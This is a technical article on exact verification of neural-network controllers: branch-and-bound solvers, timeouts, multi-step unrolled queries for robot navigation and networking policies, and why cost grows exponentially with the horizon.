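# Timeouts and scalability limits in exact neural-network verification over many time-steps

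## What exact verification of a neural network answers

Exact verification determines whether a trained neural network can ever break a stated rule. The user supplies the network, a range of allowed inputs and a description of the forbidden output. A program called the verifier then either returns an allowed input that produces the forbidden output or proves that no such input exists. Unlike testing, which checks only the inputs tried, a proof covers the whole range, which contains infinitely many points when the inputs are real-valued.

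*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early landmark, checked 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Verifiers have improved a great deal since, and developers enter them in a yearly competition. Networks that act repeatedly, such as one steering a robot, are still hard to verify. Answering a question about a dozen consecutive decisions can take hours, and sometimes the verifier reaches its time limit without an answer.

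### Networks, policies and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and, in the hidden layers, applies a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

A policy is a network that controls an agent by mapping what it observes to the action it takes. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained 780 policies to drive a Turtlebot 3, a small research robot, to a target without a map. Each policy has nine inputs (seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and distance to the target), two layers of 16 ReLUs, and three outputs (move forward, turn left and turn right). All 780 succeeded at least 96% of the time during training, so there was no obvious reason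 to prefer one over another.

A query to a verifier consists of the network N, a precondition P and a postcondition Q. The precondition restricts the inputs to those of interest. The postcondition describes outputs, and by convention it states the *negation* of the wanted property. The verifier looks for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If one exists, the verifier returns SAT (for "satisfiable") along with that input, which shows that the network violates the property. If none exists, it returns UNSAT.

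The postcondition is easy to state backwards. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it as the set of unsafe outputs, but its navigation example gives "left or right scores higher than forward", which is the safe behaviour when an obstacle lies ahead. Given that query, a verifier would return SAT as soon as it found one state in which the robot correctly turns.

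### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Katz and colleagues use this network as their running example. Its output is the absolute value of x. Let the precondition be that x lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose we want the output to stay below 0.5. The postcondition is then y ≥ 0.5. At x = −0.8, the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives 0.8, so y = 0.8. The answer is SAT, with −0.8 as the violating input, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

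Now suppose we only want the output to stay below 1.5, so the postcondition is y ≥ 1.5. Trying inputs gets us nowhere here, since every failure to find a violation leaves other inputs untried. But each ReLU has just two states. It is either active, and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. That leaves four cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs that fit | Output | Largest output |
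|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5. The answer is UNSAT, and the property holds for every x in the range.

### How a solver searches the cases

The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods solve those efficiently. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 4.3 billion for the 32 ReLUs of one navigation policy and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs in each aircraft network.

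Exact solvers therefore use branch and bound, which splits a query into cases, discards those that computed bounds settle, and splits the rest again. In the toy network, x lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound would settle the query without splitting if the postcondition were y ≥ 2.5. It is too loose for y ≥ 1.5 because it allows both ReLUs to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

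So the solver splits on the first ReLU. If it is active, x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, and y is at most 1, so the solver discards this case. If it is inactive, it outputs 0 and the second ReLU outputs at most 1, so the solver discards this case too. The solver has checked two cases instead of four. If it had been unable to discard one of them, it would have split that case on the second ReLU. In a larger network, it would keep splitting until it found a violating input or had fixed every ReLU and could solve the linear problem exactly.

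Tightening the bounds can avoid many splits on real networks. Katz and colleagues often saw that after they split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds fixed all the others. Even so, they needed about 1.5 million splits to prove one property on 41 of the aircraft networks.

### Three families of solver

Solvers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) pair a logical search engine, which makes and retracts either-or choices, with an arithmetic solver that checks whether the choices so far are consistent. Marabou, the tool used in the navigation study, is one of these solvers and began as a re-implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the solver recomputes the bounds at every new search state and feeds them straight back into the search.

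Mixed-integer programming treats the query as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. In the encoding described in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a ReLU needs such a variable only if the bounds on its input allow both positive and negative values. MIPVerify is a verifier of this kind. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which builds on MIPVerify's encoding, describes MIPVerify's complexity as exponential in the number of ReLUs that need a 0-or-1 variable.

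Tools in the third family compute lower and upper bounds layer by layer, usually on graphics processors, and branch where the bounds are too loose. The leading one is α,β-CROWN. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it took first place.

The families overlap. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that their branch-and-bound family includes earlier verification methods as special cases, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) likewise treats today's SMT-based and bound-propagation tools as forms of branch and bound. Marabou can also pass a query to a commercial mixed-integer solver, and α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer formulation on smaller networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens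 of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the state of the art as hybrid. For exact solvers, the choice of family therefore mostly affects how long an answer takes and has little effect on what the answer means.

### Sound, complete and unresolved

Exact verification requires a verifier that is both sound and complete. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if it always reaches SAT or UNSAT given enough time and memory.

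Two entrants in the 2026 competition each lack either soundness or completeness. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and optimises from the most promising samples. When it reports UNSAT, it has only failed to find a violation, and its developer calls those results "high-confidence but unsound". SuperSimple looks for a violating input, then tries to prove the property by computing bounds without branching, and returns "unknown" if neither works. It is sound but incomplete, and it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN.

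Searching for violations without attempting a proof can miss some of them. Amir and colleagues compared their verifier with gradient attacks, which adjust an input step by step towards a violation. On the same collision queries, the verifier found 2,126 violations and the attacks found 1,421. The attacks could never return UNSAT, so they could not have distinguished the 705 cases they missed from safe ones.

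Katz and colleagues prove that their verification procedure is sound, but they also say that the program implementing it does not strictly guarantee soundness, because it uses rounded floating-point arithmetic for speed.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited resources. A network has finitely many ReLUs and therefore finitely many cases, each of which is a linear problem that a solver can finish, so the search must end. This argument does not establish how long the search will take. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the developers of the verifier PyRAT call it complete for ReLU networks because it always gives a true or false result "given enough time". *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly describes sound and complete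 tools as answering "eventually".

When verification has a time limit in practice, some queries end without an answer. Verification timed out on four of the 45 aircraft networks for the property that took 1.5 million splits on the other 41. Timeouts persist despite better tools, partly because people now ask harder questions. Ladner and colleagues include a set of 60,000 queries about image classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN timed out 2,994 times with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. For one of the six networks, 14.33% of queries timed out.

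A query that ends in a timeout, a memory-out, an error or "unknown" is unresolved. The property is still either true or false, but the verifier stopped before determining which. The competition therefore awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for an unresolved query, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Assuming that a property probably holds because the verifier found no violation before timing out discards the guarantee that distinguishes a proof from a test.

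### One decision or many

Some properties concern a single decision. In the navigation study, a collision query checks whether there is a state in which an obstacle is close in front of the robot, at least one side is free, and the policy still moves forward. The precondition bounds the laser readings to match these obstacle positions, the postcondition requires that the policy choose "forward", and the query uses the network once. A SAT answer gives a state from which the robot collides at the next step.

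Other failures appear only in a sequence of actions, not in a single time-step. A robot that turns left on the spot for ever never hits anything, and each left turn may be reasonable on its own. To catch this failure, a query must cover a horizon of k consecutive time-steps and link them so that each observation follows from the previous action. The Turtlebot turns by 30° at a time, so twelve left turns bring it back to where it started, with the same readings. These policies are deterministic (the same readings always produce the same action), so a robot that has turned left twelve times in a row will keep turning left. A SAT answer over twelve steps therefore shows that the robot can get stuck turning left for ever.

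An UNSAT result rules out only this particular cycle. The robot could still, for instance, alternate between left and right, and Amir and colleagues wrote a separate two-step query for that case.

The one-step queries usually finished within seconds, the two-step queries within minutes, and the twelve-step queries usually ran for a few hours. Of the study's 4,680 queries, 9.6% reached the 12-hour time limit, all of them twelve-step queries.

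### Two meanings of "unsafe fraction"

People who run many queries usually want to sum them up in one number, and "unsafe fraction" can stand for two quite different ones.

A violation rate can mean the share of policies, or of queries, with a violation. In the navigation study, 752 of the 780 policies (96%) violated at least one of the three collision properties, while 2,126 of the 2,340 queries (91%) returned SAT, meaning the verifier found a violation. The first figure is higher because a policy counts as a violator even if it fails only one of its three queries. In both counts, a policy that fails in a single unusual state counts the same as one that fails almost everywhere.

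It can also mean the share of *states*, or inputs, on which one network fails. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call this the violation rate, which is the fraction of inputs allowed by the precondition that violate the property. Their toy network should never output a negative number, and a single input that gives −5 is enough for a verifier to return SAT. On a fine grid of inputs, they found that 8,951 of 10,201 points violated the property, a rate of 87.7%.

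We can learn little about this second number from a SAT result. In the network we checked by hand, with x between −1 and 1, the postcondition y ≥ 0.5 holds on half the range and y ≥ 0.99 on one hundredth of it, yet both queries return SAT. Likewise, the 96% in the navigation study is a share of policies, and it doesn't show whether any one of them would drive into an obstacle from most of the states in the query or from almost none.

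## Writing a query that spans many time-steps

Most verifiers check a single application of a network, so Marzari and colleagues class Marabou, α,β-CROWN and most of the other tools in their survey as "step-wise". To verify a run of several decisions, the user has to turn the whole run into one larger network and add constraints that connect its parts by describing how the world responds to each action. The verifier has no other information about those responses, so any mistake or simplification in the constraints changes what its answer means.

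In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues described a general way to write queries that span many time-steps and built a tool called whiRL around it. They used whiRL on networks that control internet traffic, video streaming and job scheduling. The navigation study applies the same ideas to a robot.

### Copies of the network and a transition relation

In whiRL, a state is simply an input to the network. The user supplies a range for each input, and then:

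- a condition I(x), true of the states in which a run may start;
- a transition relation T(x, x′), true when state x′ may follow state x;
- a condition that marks either the bad states, B(x), or the good ones, G(x).

The network's output at x determines the action, so T usually depends on both x and that output. B and G may also depend on the output.

whiRL then places k copies of the network side by side and treats them as one network with k times as many inputs and outputs. This is unrolling. The copies have identical weights and no connections between them. Only the precondition joins them: it requires the first copy's input to satisfy I, and each later copy's input to follow from the one before under T. The postcondition describes the failure. A precondition of this kind constrains outputs as well as inputs, which goes beyond the usual definition, but Marabou and many other verifiers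 accept it.

For one of the navigation policies, a twelve-step query contains 108 inputs, 384 ReLUs and 36 outputs.

Until recently, the standard file format for queries could not directly express a query over several copies of a network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 of the format assumed one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge the copies into a single model file. A solver that receives the merged file cannot share bounds between the copies, and the file it verifies is not the one that runs on the device. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and state that one is equal to another.

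### Safety, liveness and bounded liveness

Searching for violations only among runs of at most k steps is called bounded model checking. whiRL offers three formulas for it. In each, the verifier looks for states x₁, …, x_k that make the whole formula true, and all three begin with the same requirement, which we can call Run:

Run = I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(x_{k−1}, x_k)

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. The query for a violation is

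Run and (B(x₁) or … or B(x_k))

Eliyahu and colleagues tested Aurora, a network that adjusts how fast a computer sends data over the internet. In one of their safety queries, a state is bad if Aurora does not reduce its sending rate when the recent history shows low delay and heavy packet loss. whiRL found a bad state with k = 1.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. To violate it, the system must be able to go on for ever without reaching a good state, and a finite query can show this by finding a loop:

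Run and (no state from x₁ to x_k is good) and (x_k equals an earlier state)

The reasoning is the same as for the robot's twelve left turns. The formula misses any endless run that never returns exactly to an earlier state. Such runs are possible when the inputs are real numbers.

Eliyahu and colleagues also posed the heavy-loss property in this form, with the same condition on the state. Aurora should not keep or raise its rate *indefinitely* while packets are being lost. This time whiRL found no violation for any k up to 8, and timed out at 9 and 10. So whether we call Aurora unsafe under heavy loss depends on which formula we choose, because it sometimes fails to slow down when it should but has no loop of up to eight steps in which it keeps failing.

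The loop formula can also be useless. Pensieve, a network that picks the resolution for each four-second chunk of a video, takes the number of remaining chunks as one of its inputs. That number falls by one at every step, so no state can recur, and the query would return UNSAT for any controller, however bad. For such cases whiRL has a weaker formula, bounded liveness, which drops the loop and only requires a long enough stretch without a good state:

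Run and (no state from x_l to x_k is good)

The user chooses l and k. With this formula, whiRL found a violation for every k from 2 to 8. In the longest violation, Pensieve streams a 36-second video at the lowest resolution after the first chunk, although every chunk takes less time to download than to play.

An UNSAT answer to any of these queries holds only for the chosen k. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest starting with a small k and raising it as time allows.

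Some useful properties fit none of these three patterns. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) extends bounded model checking to any property written in linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" that can be nested. It also shows that verification is undecidable when the property has no time bound, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Its procedures for such properties are therefore either sound or complete, and they still examine finite paths.

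### A three-copy example

Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate the construction with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and one output. Both inputs always lie between −1 and 1. When the output is positive, the environment raises both inputs by at most ½; otherwise, it lowers them by at most ½. The output should stay below 10. The example uses k = 3.

Call the inputs of copy t a_t and b_t, and its output y_t. The precondition is then:

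- all six inputs lie between −1 and 1;
- for t = 1 and 2, if y_t > 0, then a_{t+1} lies between a_t and a_t + ½, and b_{t+1} between b_t and b_t + ½;
- for t = 1 and 2, if y_t ≤ 0, then a_{t+1} lies between a_t − ½ and a_t, and b_{t+1} between b_t − ½ and b_t.

The postcondition is y₁ ≥ 10 or y₂ ≥ 10 or y₃ ≥ 10.

Eliyahu and colleagues don't give the answer, but we can work it out by hand. One ReLU in the first hidden layer receives −5a + b + 2, which is at most 8. In the second hidden layer, one ReLU has a weight of −2 and can only lower the output. The other receives at most 8 + 1 = 9, so no copy can output more than 9, and the answer is UNSAT.

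This argument does not use the transition relation, which could not have mattered at any threshold because the run may start anywhere in the input range. Any bad state would itself be a permitted starting state, so a query with k = 1 would find it. Unrolling a safety query is only worthwhile when the starting states are restricted, so that the question is whether the system can reach a bad state from them. Liveness queries are different because a single state cannot show that a failure continues.

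The example also shows how easy it is to miswrite a query. The paper's formula numbers the six inputs x₁ to x₆, two per copy, but links x₁ to x₂ and x₂ to x₃. This ties the first copy's two inputs to each other and leaves the third copy unconnected to the rest. The upper bound on each input is also written as i instead of 1. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, and the errors are harmless in a toy example, but a verifier given this formula would check a different property without any warning.

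### Exact and over-permissive transition relations

A transition relation is exact if T(x, x′) is true when x′ can follow x in the real system and false otherwise. Every run that satisfies it is a run of that system, so a SAT answer means the violation is real. The relation in the toy example is exact.

Often nobody can write down the exact transition relation, or the verifier could not handle it. The usual remedy is an over-approximation, a T that allows every step the real system can take and perhaps some that it cannot. UNSAT stays valid because the search still covers every real run. SAT becomes less certain because the violating run may contain a step that the real system cannot take, which would make the counterexample spurious. To check, the user has to replay the run on the real system or a faithful simulator.

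The absolute-value network from the previous section shows both effects. Suppose it controls a system whose state is x, and each step subtracts the network's output from the state, so x′ = x − |x|. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, the next state is always 0. Now suppose the person writing the query knows only that a step moves a positive state some of the way towards 0, and so allows any x′ between 0 and x.

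- Can the second output reach 0.5? Under the permissive relation the answer is SAT, for instance with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.7. This counterexample is spurious, since the real system goes from 0.8 to 0.
- Can the second output reach 1.5? The answer is UNSAT, because x₂ is at most 1 even under the permissive relation. The real system therefore can't reach 1.5 either.

The opposite mistake, leaving out of T something the real system can do, is worse because the verifier never searches the runs where it happens. An UNSAT answer then no longer rules out a violation in the real system.

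Queries often allow behaviours that the real system doesn't have, because most verifiers accept only linear or piecewise-linear constraints and few physical systems obey these exactly. *OVERT* (2021) encloses non-linear dynamics in piecewise-linear relations, then unrolls those relations over time. Because the relations include every behaviour of the original system, a proof for the approximation also holds for the original.

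Eliyahu and colleagues dealt with non-linearity differently for Pensieve. Its inputs include past download times and past throughputs, which depend on each other non-linearly, so they fixed one of the two in each query. This keeps the constraints linear, but an UNSAT answer applies only to the fixed values.

It helps to include any part of the relation that is known exactly. Aurora's 30 inputs are three measurements for each of the last ten steps. At the next step, 27 of those values remain, shifted by one place, and three are new. whiRL requires the shifted values to match, which removes many impossible runs from the search.

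### The navigation study's queries

Amir and colleagues trained their 780 policies with three algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. For each algorithm they used 52 random seeds and kept five policies per seed, saved at different stages of training, which gave 260 policies. DDQN trains a network to estimate the value of each action. Reinforce and PPO train a network to prefer some actions over others, and the resulting policies normally choose actions at random, weighted by those preferences. For verification, Amir and colleagues treated all the policies as deterministic, always taking the action with the highest output. They gave each hidden layer 16 units instead of the 64 used in earlier work on the same task, because the smaller networks did about as well and were quicker to verify.

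They posed six queries per policy. Laser readings are in metres from the centre of the robot, up to a maximum of 1.

| Query | Copies | Laser readings | Forbidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 1 | front 0.135–0.185, others at least 0.2 | move forward |
| Left collision | 1 | 30° left of front 0.135–0.185, others at least 0.2 | move forward |
| Right collision | 1 | 30° right of front 0.135–0.185, others at least 0.2 | move forward |
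| Alternating loop | 2 | all at least 0.2 | turn right, then left |
| Left cycle | 12 | all at least 0.2 | turn left twelve times |
| Right cycle | 12 | all at least 0.2 | turn right twelve times |

In every query the target is at least 0.2 away, so the robot has not yet arrived.

Each of the three collision queries allows exactly one short reading, so a policy could pass all three and still drive into a wall. If a flat wall is 17 cm directly ahead, the beams 30° to either side hit it at 17 / cos 30° ≈ 19.6 cm. That is also under the 20 cm minimum, so none of the queries covers this state.

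The loop queries need a transition relation, which is hard to write because the robot has no map. When the robot moves forward, all its readings change in a way that depends on the shape of the obstacles around it, which the policy never sees. A relation that ignored this would let obstacles vanish from one step to the next. Amir and colleagues therefore gave up on checking the natural liveness property, that the robot eventually reaches its target, and looked only for loops in which it turns on the spot.

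Turning on the spot is easy to describe because Amir and colleagues set the angle between neighbouring laser beams to 30°, the same as the turning angle. If the seven readings from left to right are l₁, …, l₇ and the robot turns right, the next readings are l₂, …, l₇, l₈. Six are old values shifted by one place, and only l₈ is new. Amir and colleagues call this the sliding window. A left turn works the same way in the other direction. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it changes by 30°.

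Over twelve steps, the sliding window reduces the 84 laser inputs of the twelve copies to 18 free readings, seven at the first step and one more at each of the other eleven. A full circle contains only twelve directions at 30° intervals, so six of those 18 must repeat earlier ones, and twelve distances determine all 84 inputs. Amir and colleagues say their encoding guarantees that the robot returns to exactly the same configuration, which requires those repeats. The verifier still has to handle 384 ReLUs, but it has far fewer independent inputs to search over.

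If all three loop queries returned UNSAT, they would rule out every endless loop in which the robot turns on the spot, as long as no obstacle is within 0.2 and we leave aside the margin that Amir and colleagues added to the queries. While the robot turns on the spot among fixed obstacles, it can face only twelve directions, and a deterministic policy always does the same thing in each. If the robot never moves forward, it either turns the same way in all twelve directions, which is a left or right cycle, or reaches a direction in which it turns back. Back in the previous direction, it makes the same turn as before, so it alternates between the two directions for ever.

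### The margin a violation had to exceed

A deterministic robot moves forward whenever "forward" has the highest output, even by a small margin. The queries required the forbidden action to beat the alternatives by a minimum margin, so that the verifier returned only strong violations. Amir and colleagues describe this as common practice.

The three algorithms produce outputs on very different scales, so Amir and colleagues set the margin separately for each. They collected about 4,000 decisions per algorithm from 100 simulated episodes, measured the gap between the highest and second-highest outputs, and used the 75th percentile of those gaps as the margin. For the loop queries they divided this value by k, to compensate for the constraints that each further step adds.

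| Algorithm | One step | Two steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.0035 |
| Reinforce | 1.904 | 0.952 | 0.159 |
| PPO | 4.821 | 2.411 | 0.402 |

The one-step margin is set so high that about three quarters of the decisions in the sample would fall short of it. Suppose a PPO policy faces an obstacle and outputs 6 for "forward" and 2 for each turn. The robot drives into the obstacle, but the gap between the outputs is only 4, so this state does not count as a violation. If the gap is below 4.821 in every such state, the query returns UNSAT.

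A SAT answer holds with or without the margin, because a violation by a wide margin is still a violation. An UNSAT answer means only that the policy never makes the forbidden choice by at least the margin. Removing the margin could therefore turn UNSAT answers into SAT but never the reverse, so the reported share of policies that violated a collision property, 96%, is if anything too low.

The margin also limits comparisons between horizons. For PPO, a gap of 4 is too small to count in a collision query, but it is almost ten times what each turn needs in a twelve-step query. If policies violate the collision and cycle properties at different rates, part of the difference may come from the margin, so we can't attribute it all to the longer horizon. Comparisons between algorithms at the same horizon are more reliable, since each margin is equally selective relative to that algorithm's own decisions.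 Still, a margin of zero would have needed no calibration and would have matched what the robot does.

### Properties that compare two inputs

All the queries so far mark certain states, or certain actions in those states, as bad. Some reasonable requirements for a controller don't fit this form. For example, a video streamer should not choose a lower resolution because the connection got faster. Checking this requires comparing its choices in two states.

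Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, pose properties of this kind by placing two copies of the policy side by side and requiring the second input to equal the first plus a small, bounded change. A monotonicity property requires the action to move in the expected direction, or at least not too far in the wrong one. A robustness property requires that a small input change never causes a large change in the action. For a controller that chooses among discrete actions, they write one query for each forbidden pair, such as 1440p before the change and 240p after it.

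Using two copies of the network in a query widens the range of properties it can express for networking controllers. In a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of users, Zangooei and colleagues found a state in which changing the inputs by at most 0.001 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29, out of 30. But the two copies represent alternative inputs at the same time-step, with no transition relation between them, so the query does not cover a longer horizon. Comparing two runs of k steps would take 2k copies.

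They describe earlier work, including whiRL, as limited to properties around fixed input points, which is not quite right. whiRL's Aurora queries let the run start anywhere and allow ranges of delay and loss. Some of those ranges are very narrow, though, and Eliyahu and colleagues themselves call the choice of constants "fairly ad hoc".

The width of the input ranges can change the verification result. Zangooei and colleagues checked three properties of a retrained Aurora. When they restricted each input to the middle 70% of its range, all three solvers they tried proved every property. Over the full range, one solver found violations of every property and the other two timed out.

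The treatment of a boundary case can also change what a query checks. Zangooei and colleagues define a violation as a change of *more than* d levels, and they set d = 3 for Pensieve. Only three pairs of its six resolutions are more than three levels apart, but their monotonicity check uses six queries, including drops of exactly three levels, such as 720p to 240p. The queries for the radio controller also count a change of exactly d as a violation. One of the robustness violations they report is a move from 9 units to 1 with a tolerance of 8, which their written definition would allow.

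## Why the cost rises with the number of steps

A twelve-step query contains twelve linked copies of the network, so it is about twelve times as large as a one-step query. Yet in the navigation study, solving it took hours instead of seconds, because the number of cases a solver may have to check multiplies with each copy.

### The query grows linearly, the cases exponentially

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti prove that a query about the states a system can reach after t steps needs at most t + 1 times as many continuous variables and 0-or-1 variables, of each kind, as a description of one step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give a similar count for recurrent networks, whose memory units carry values from one step to the next. Unrolling a network with n memory units over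 t steps adds (t − 1) × n nodes.

The cases grow differently, because each additional ReLU doubles the number of possible patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. For the navigation policies, the numbers are:

| Steps | ReLUs | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2³² ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 2 | 64 | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 12 | 384 | 2³⁸⁴ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹¹⁵ |

The patterns multiply only because the query links the copies. If the copies shared no inputs, a solver could treat the twelve-step query as twelve separate queries and check at most 12 × 4.3 billion patterns. But a left cycle requires twelve left turns among the same obstacles. Readings that make the first copy turn left may lead to readings that make the second copy turn right, so the solver must find a pattern for each copy that is compatible with all the others.

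### Why solvers meet so few of these patterns

Most activation patterns correspond to no input. For example, if ten first-layer ReLUs all take the same single number as input, each switches state at one point on the number line. These ten points divide the line into at most 11 intervals, so at most 11 of the 1,024 patterns can occur, not counting any that occur only at the switching points.

With more inputs, each first-layer ReLU switches state along a flat boundary, and geometry again limits how many pieces these boundaries can divide the input space into. A one-step navigation query has nine inputs and 16 first-layer ReLUs, so up to 50,643 of the 65,536 patterns can occur, and the limit hardly helps. A twelve-step query has 192 first-layer ReLUs but only 14 independent inputs (twelve distances to obstacles, and the angle and distance to the target), so at most about 7 × 10²⁰ of the 6 ×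 10⁵⁷ first-layer patterns can occur. The limit helps much more here because the sliding window keeps the number of inputs from growing in proportion to the number of ReLUs.

Bounds then rule out many of the remaining cases in groups, which is how Reluplex could handle most of the aircraft networks even though each has 300 ReLUs.

How many splits a solver needs also depends on their order. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate this with a small network:

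y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1.

Suppose we ask whether y can reach 0.5. If the solver splits on the second ReLU first, it needs two cases:

- Inactive: the second ReLU outputs 0, so y is at most 0.
- Active: x₁ is at least x₂, which is at least 0, so the first ReLU must be active too. Then y = −x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.

If the solver splits on the first ReLU instead, the inactive case is again easy, because both ReLUs output 0. In the active case, the second ReLU could still be in either state, and simple bounds only show that y is at most 1. The solver therefore has to split again, which makes three cases in total. One extra case hardly matters here, but in a deep search it can recur at every level.

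Swisa and Katz use a different query, whether y can fall to −0.5, and say that starting with the second ReLU makes the solver check all four patterns. This overstates the effect, since the first ReLU can be in only one state once the second is active.

### Bounds loosen from one copy to the next

Bounds are less helpful later in a run if each copy's output feeds into the next copy. Hosseini and colleagues show this with a small recurrent network. At each step it receives two fresh inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and updates a stored value z, which starts at 0:

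new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + old z)

The first inner ReLU is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so simple bounds allow z to rise by 1 at every step. They give a range of 0 to 1 after one step, 0 to 2 after two and 0 to 3 after three. But z actually stays at 0. The first inner ReLU reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1, and the second is then at least 1. The bounds don't account for this connection, so their error accumulates with each step.

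Suppose the network also contained a ReLU with input z − 2.5, which would always be inactive. Bounds would prove this for the first two steps, but from the third step on they would be too loose, and the solver might have to split on the ReLU. Bounds loosen in the same way in tools that bound the reachable states one step at a time.

Some ReLUs get no harder to settle with more steps. The second inner ReLU is active at every step because its input, x₁ + x₂, is never negative. Hosseini and colleagues first compute bounds like this on ReLU inputs, then give the exact solver a problem with fewer ReLUs to split on.

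This loosening does not occur in the navigation queries. A cycle query fixes the action at every step, so the next readings depend only on the previous readings, and no copy's output feeds into another. Every laser reading lies between 0.2 and 1 at the twelfth step, as it does at the first. The target's angle has an even narrower range than in a one-step query, because it shifts by a twelfth of its full range at each step and must stay within that range throughout. At any one step, it can therefore vary over only a twelfth of the range. The long run times in that study must therefore come mainly from combining the copies.

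### What no algorithm can avoid

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid the exponential growth, because Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying a single ReLU network is NP-hard. Such a proof works by expressing a problem already known to be hard as a network.

A suitable problem is 3-SAT. It consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. A simple translation gives the network one input per variable, between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. It then needs two kinds of output:

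- For the clause "a or b or not c", ReLU(c − a − b). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- For each variable x, x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so it excludes values in between.

The query is whether all the outputs can be 0 at once, and the answer is SAT exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Since the network is about as large as the 3-SAT problem, a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Nobody has found an algorithm that does this, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

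In the worst case, a solver that tries every pattern must try 2ⁿ of them for one copy with n nodes and 2^(t·n) for t copies. Eliyahu and colleagues attribute this growth to the problem being NP-complete, but NP-completeness doesn't imply these figures or show that a particular query is hard. The theorem also covers networks in general, whereas an unrolled query repeats the same weights in every copy.

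Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can always reach an answer for any system that piecewise-linear constraints describe exactly. They rewrite a bounded property as statements such as "after three steps, this linear inequality holds", joined by "and", "or" and "not". This turns the question into a finite mixed-integer problem. The solver has to consider both halves of an "or" together on the same run, because some runs may satisfy one half while the rest satisfy the other.

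Without a bound on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* proves this using one agent with a recurrent policy, in an environment where each action becomes the next state. The problem is to decide whether the first component of the action ever exceeds a constant c between 0 and 1. An earlier theorem showed that no algorithm can do this for every recurrent network, because a recurrent network with exact arithmetic can run any computer program. An algorithm that could decide whether the output ever exceeds c could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which is known to be impossible.

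The navigation policies have no memory of their own. An earlier paper claimed undecidability for such policies too, but Hosseini and colleagues found a mistake in its proof. The proof uses ReLUs to build a function with a sudden jump, but combining ReLUs can only produce continuous functions. The conclusion probably holds anyway, because the environment can serve as the memory. If each action becomes the next state, a memoryless network works on its own previous output, much as a recurrent one does.

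A tool can still settle individual cases even though the general problem is undecidable. Some controllers have an invariant that proves them safe at every step, and a solver may find it quickly.

### Finding one violation or closing every case

A solver can return SAT as soon as it finds one violating input, but it must rule out every case before it can return UNSAT. A lucky first guess can therefore produce SAT almost at once, but it can't shorten an UNSAT proof in the same way. SAT can still be slow when the violating inputs occupy a tiny part of the range, because the solver may rule out nearly every other case before it reaches them.

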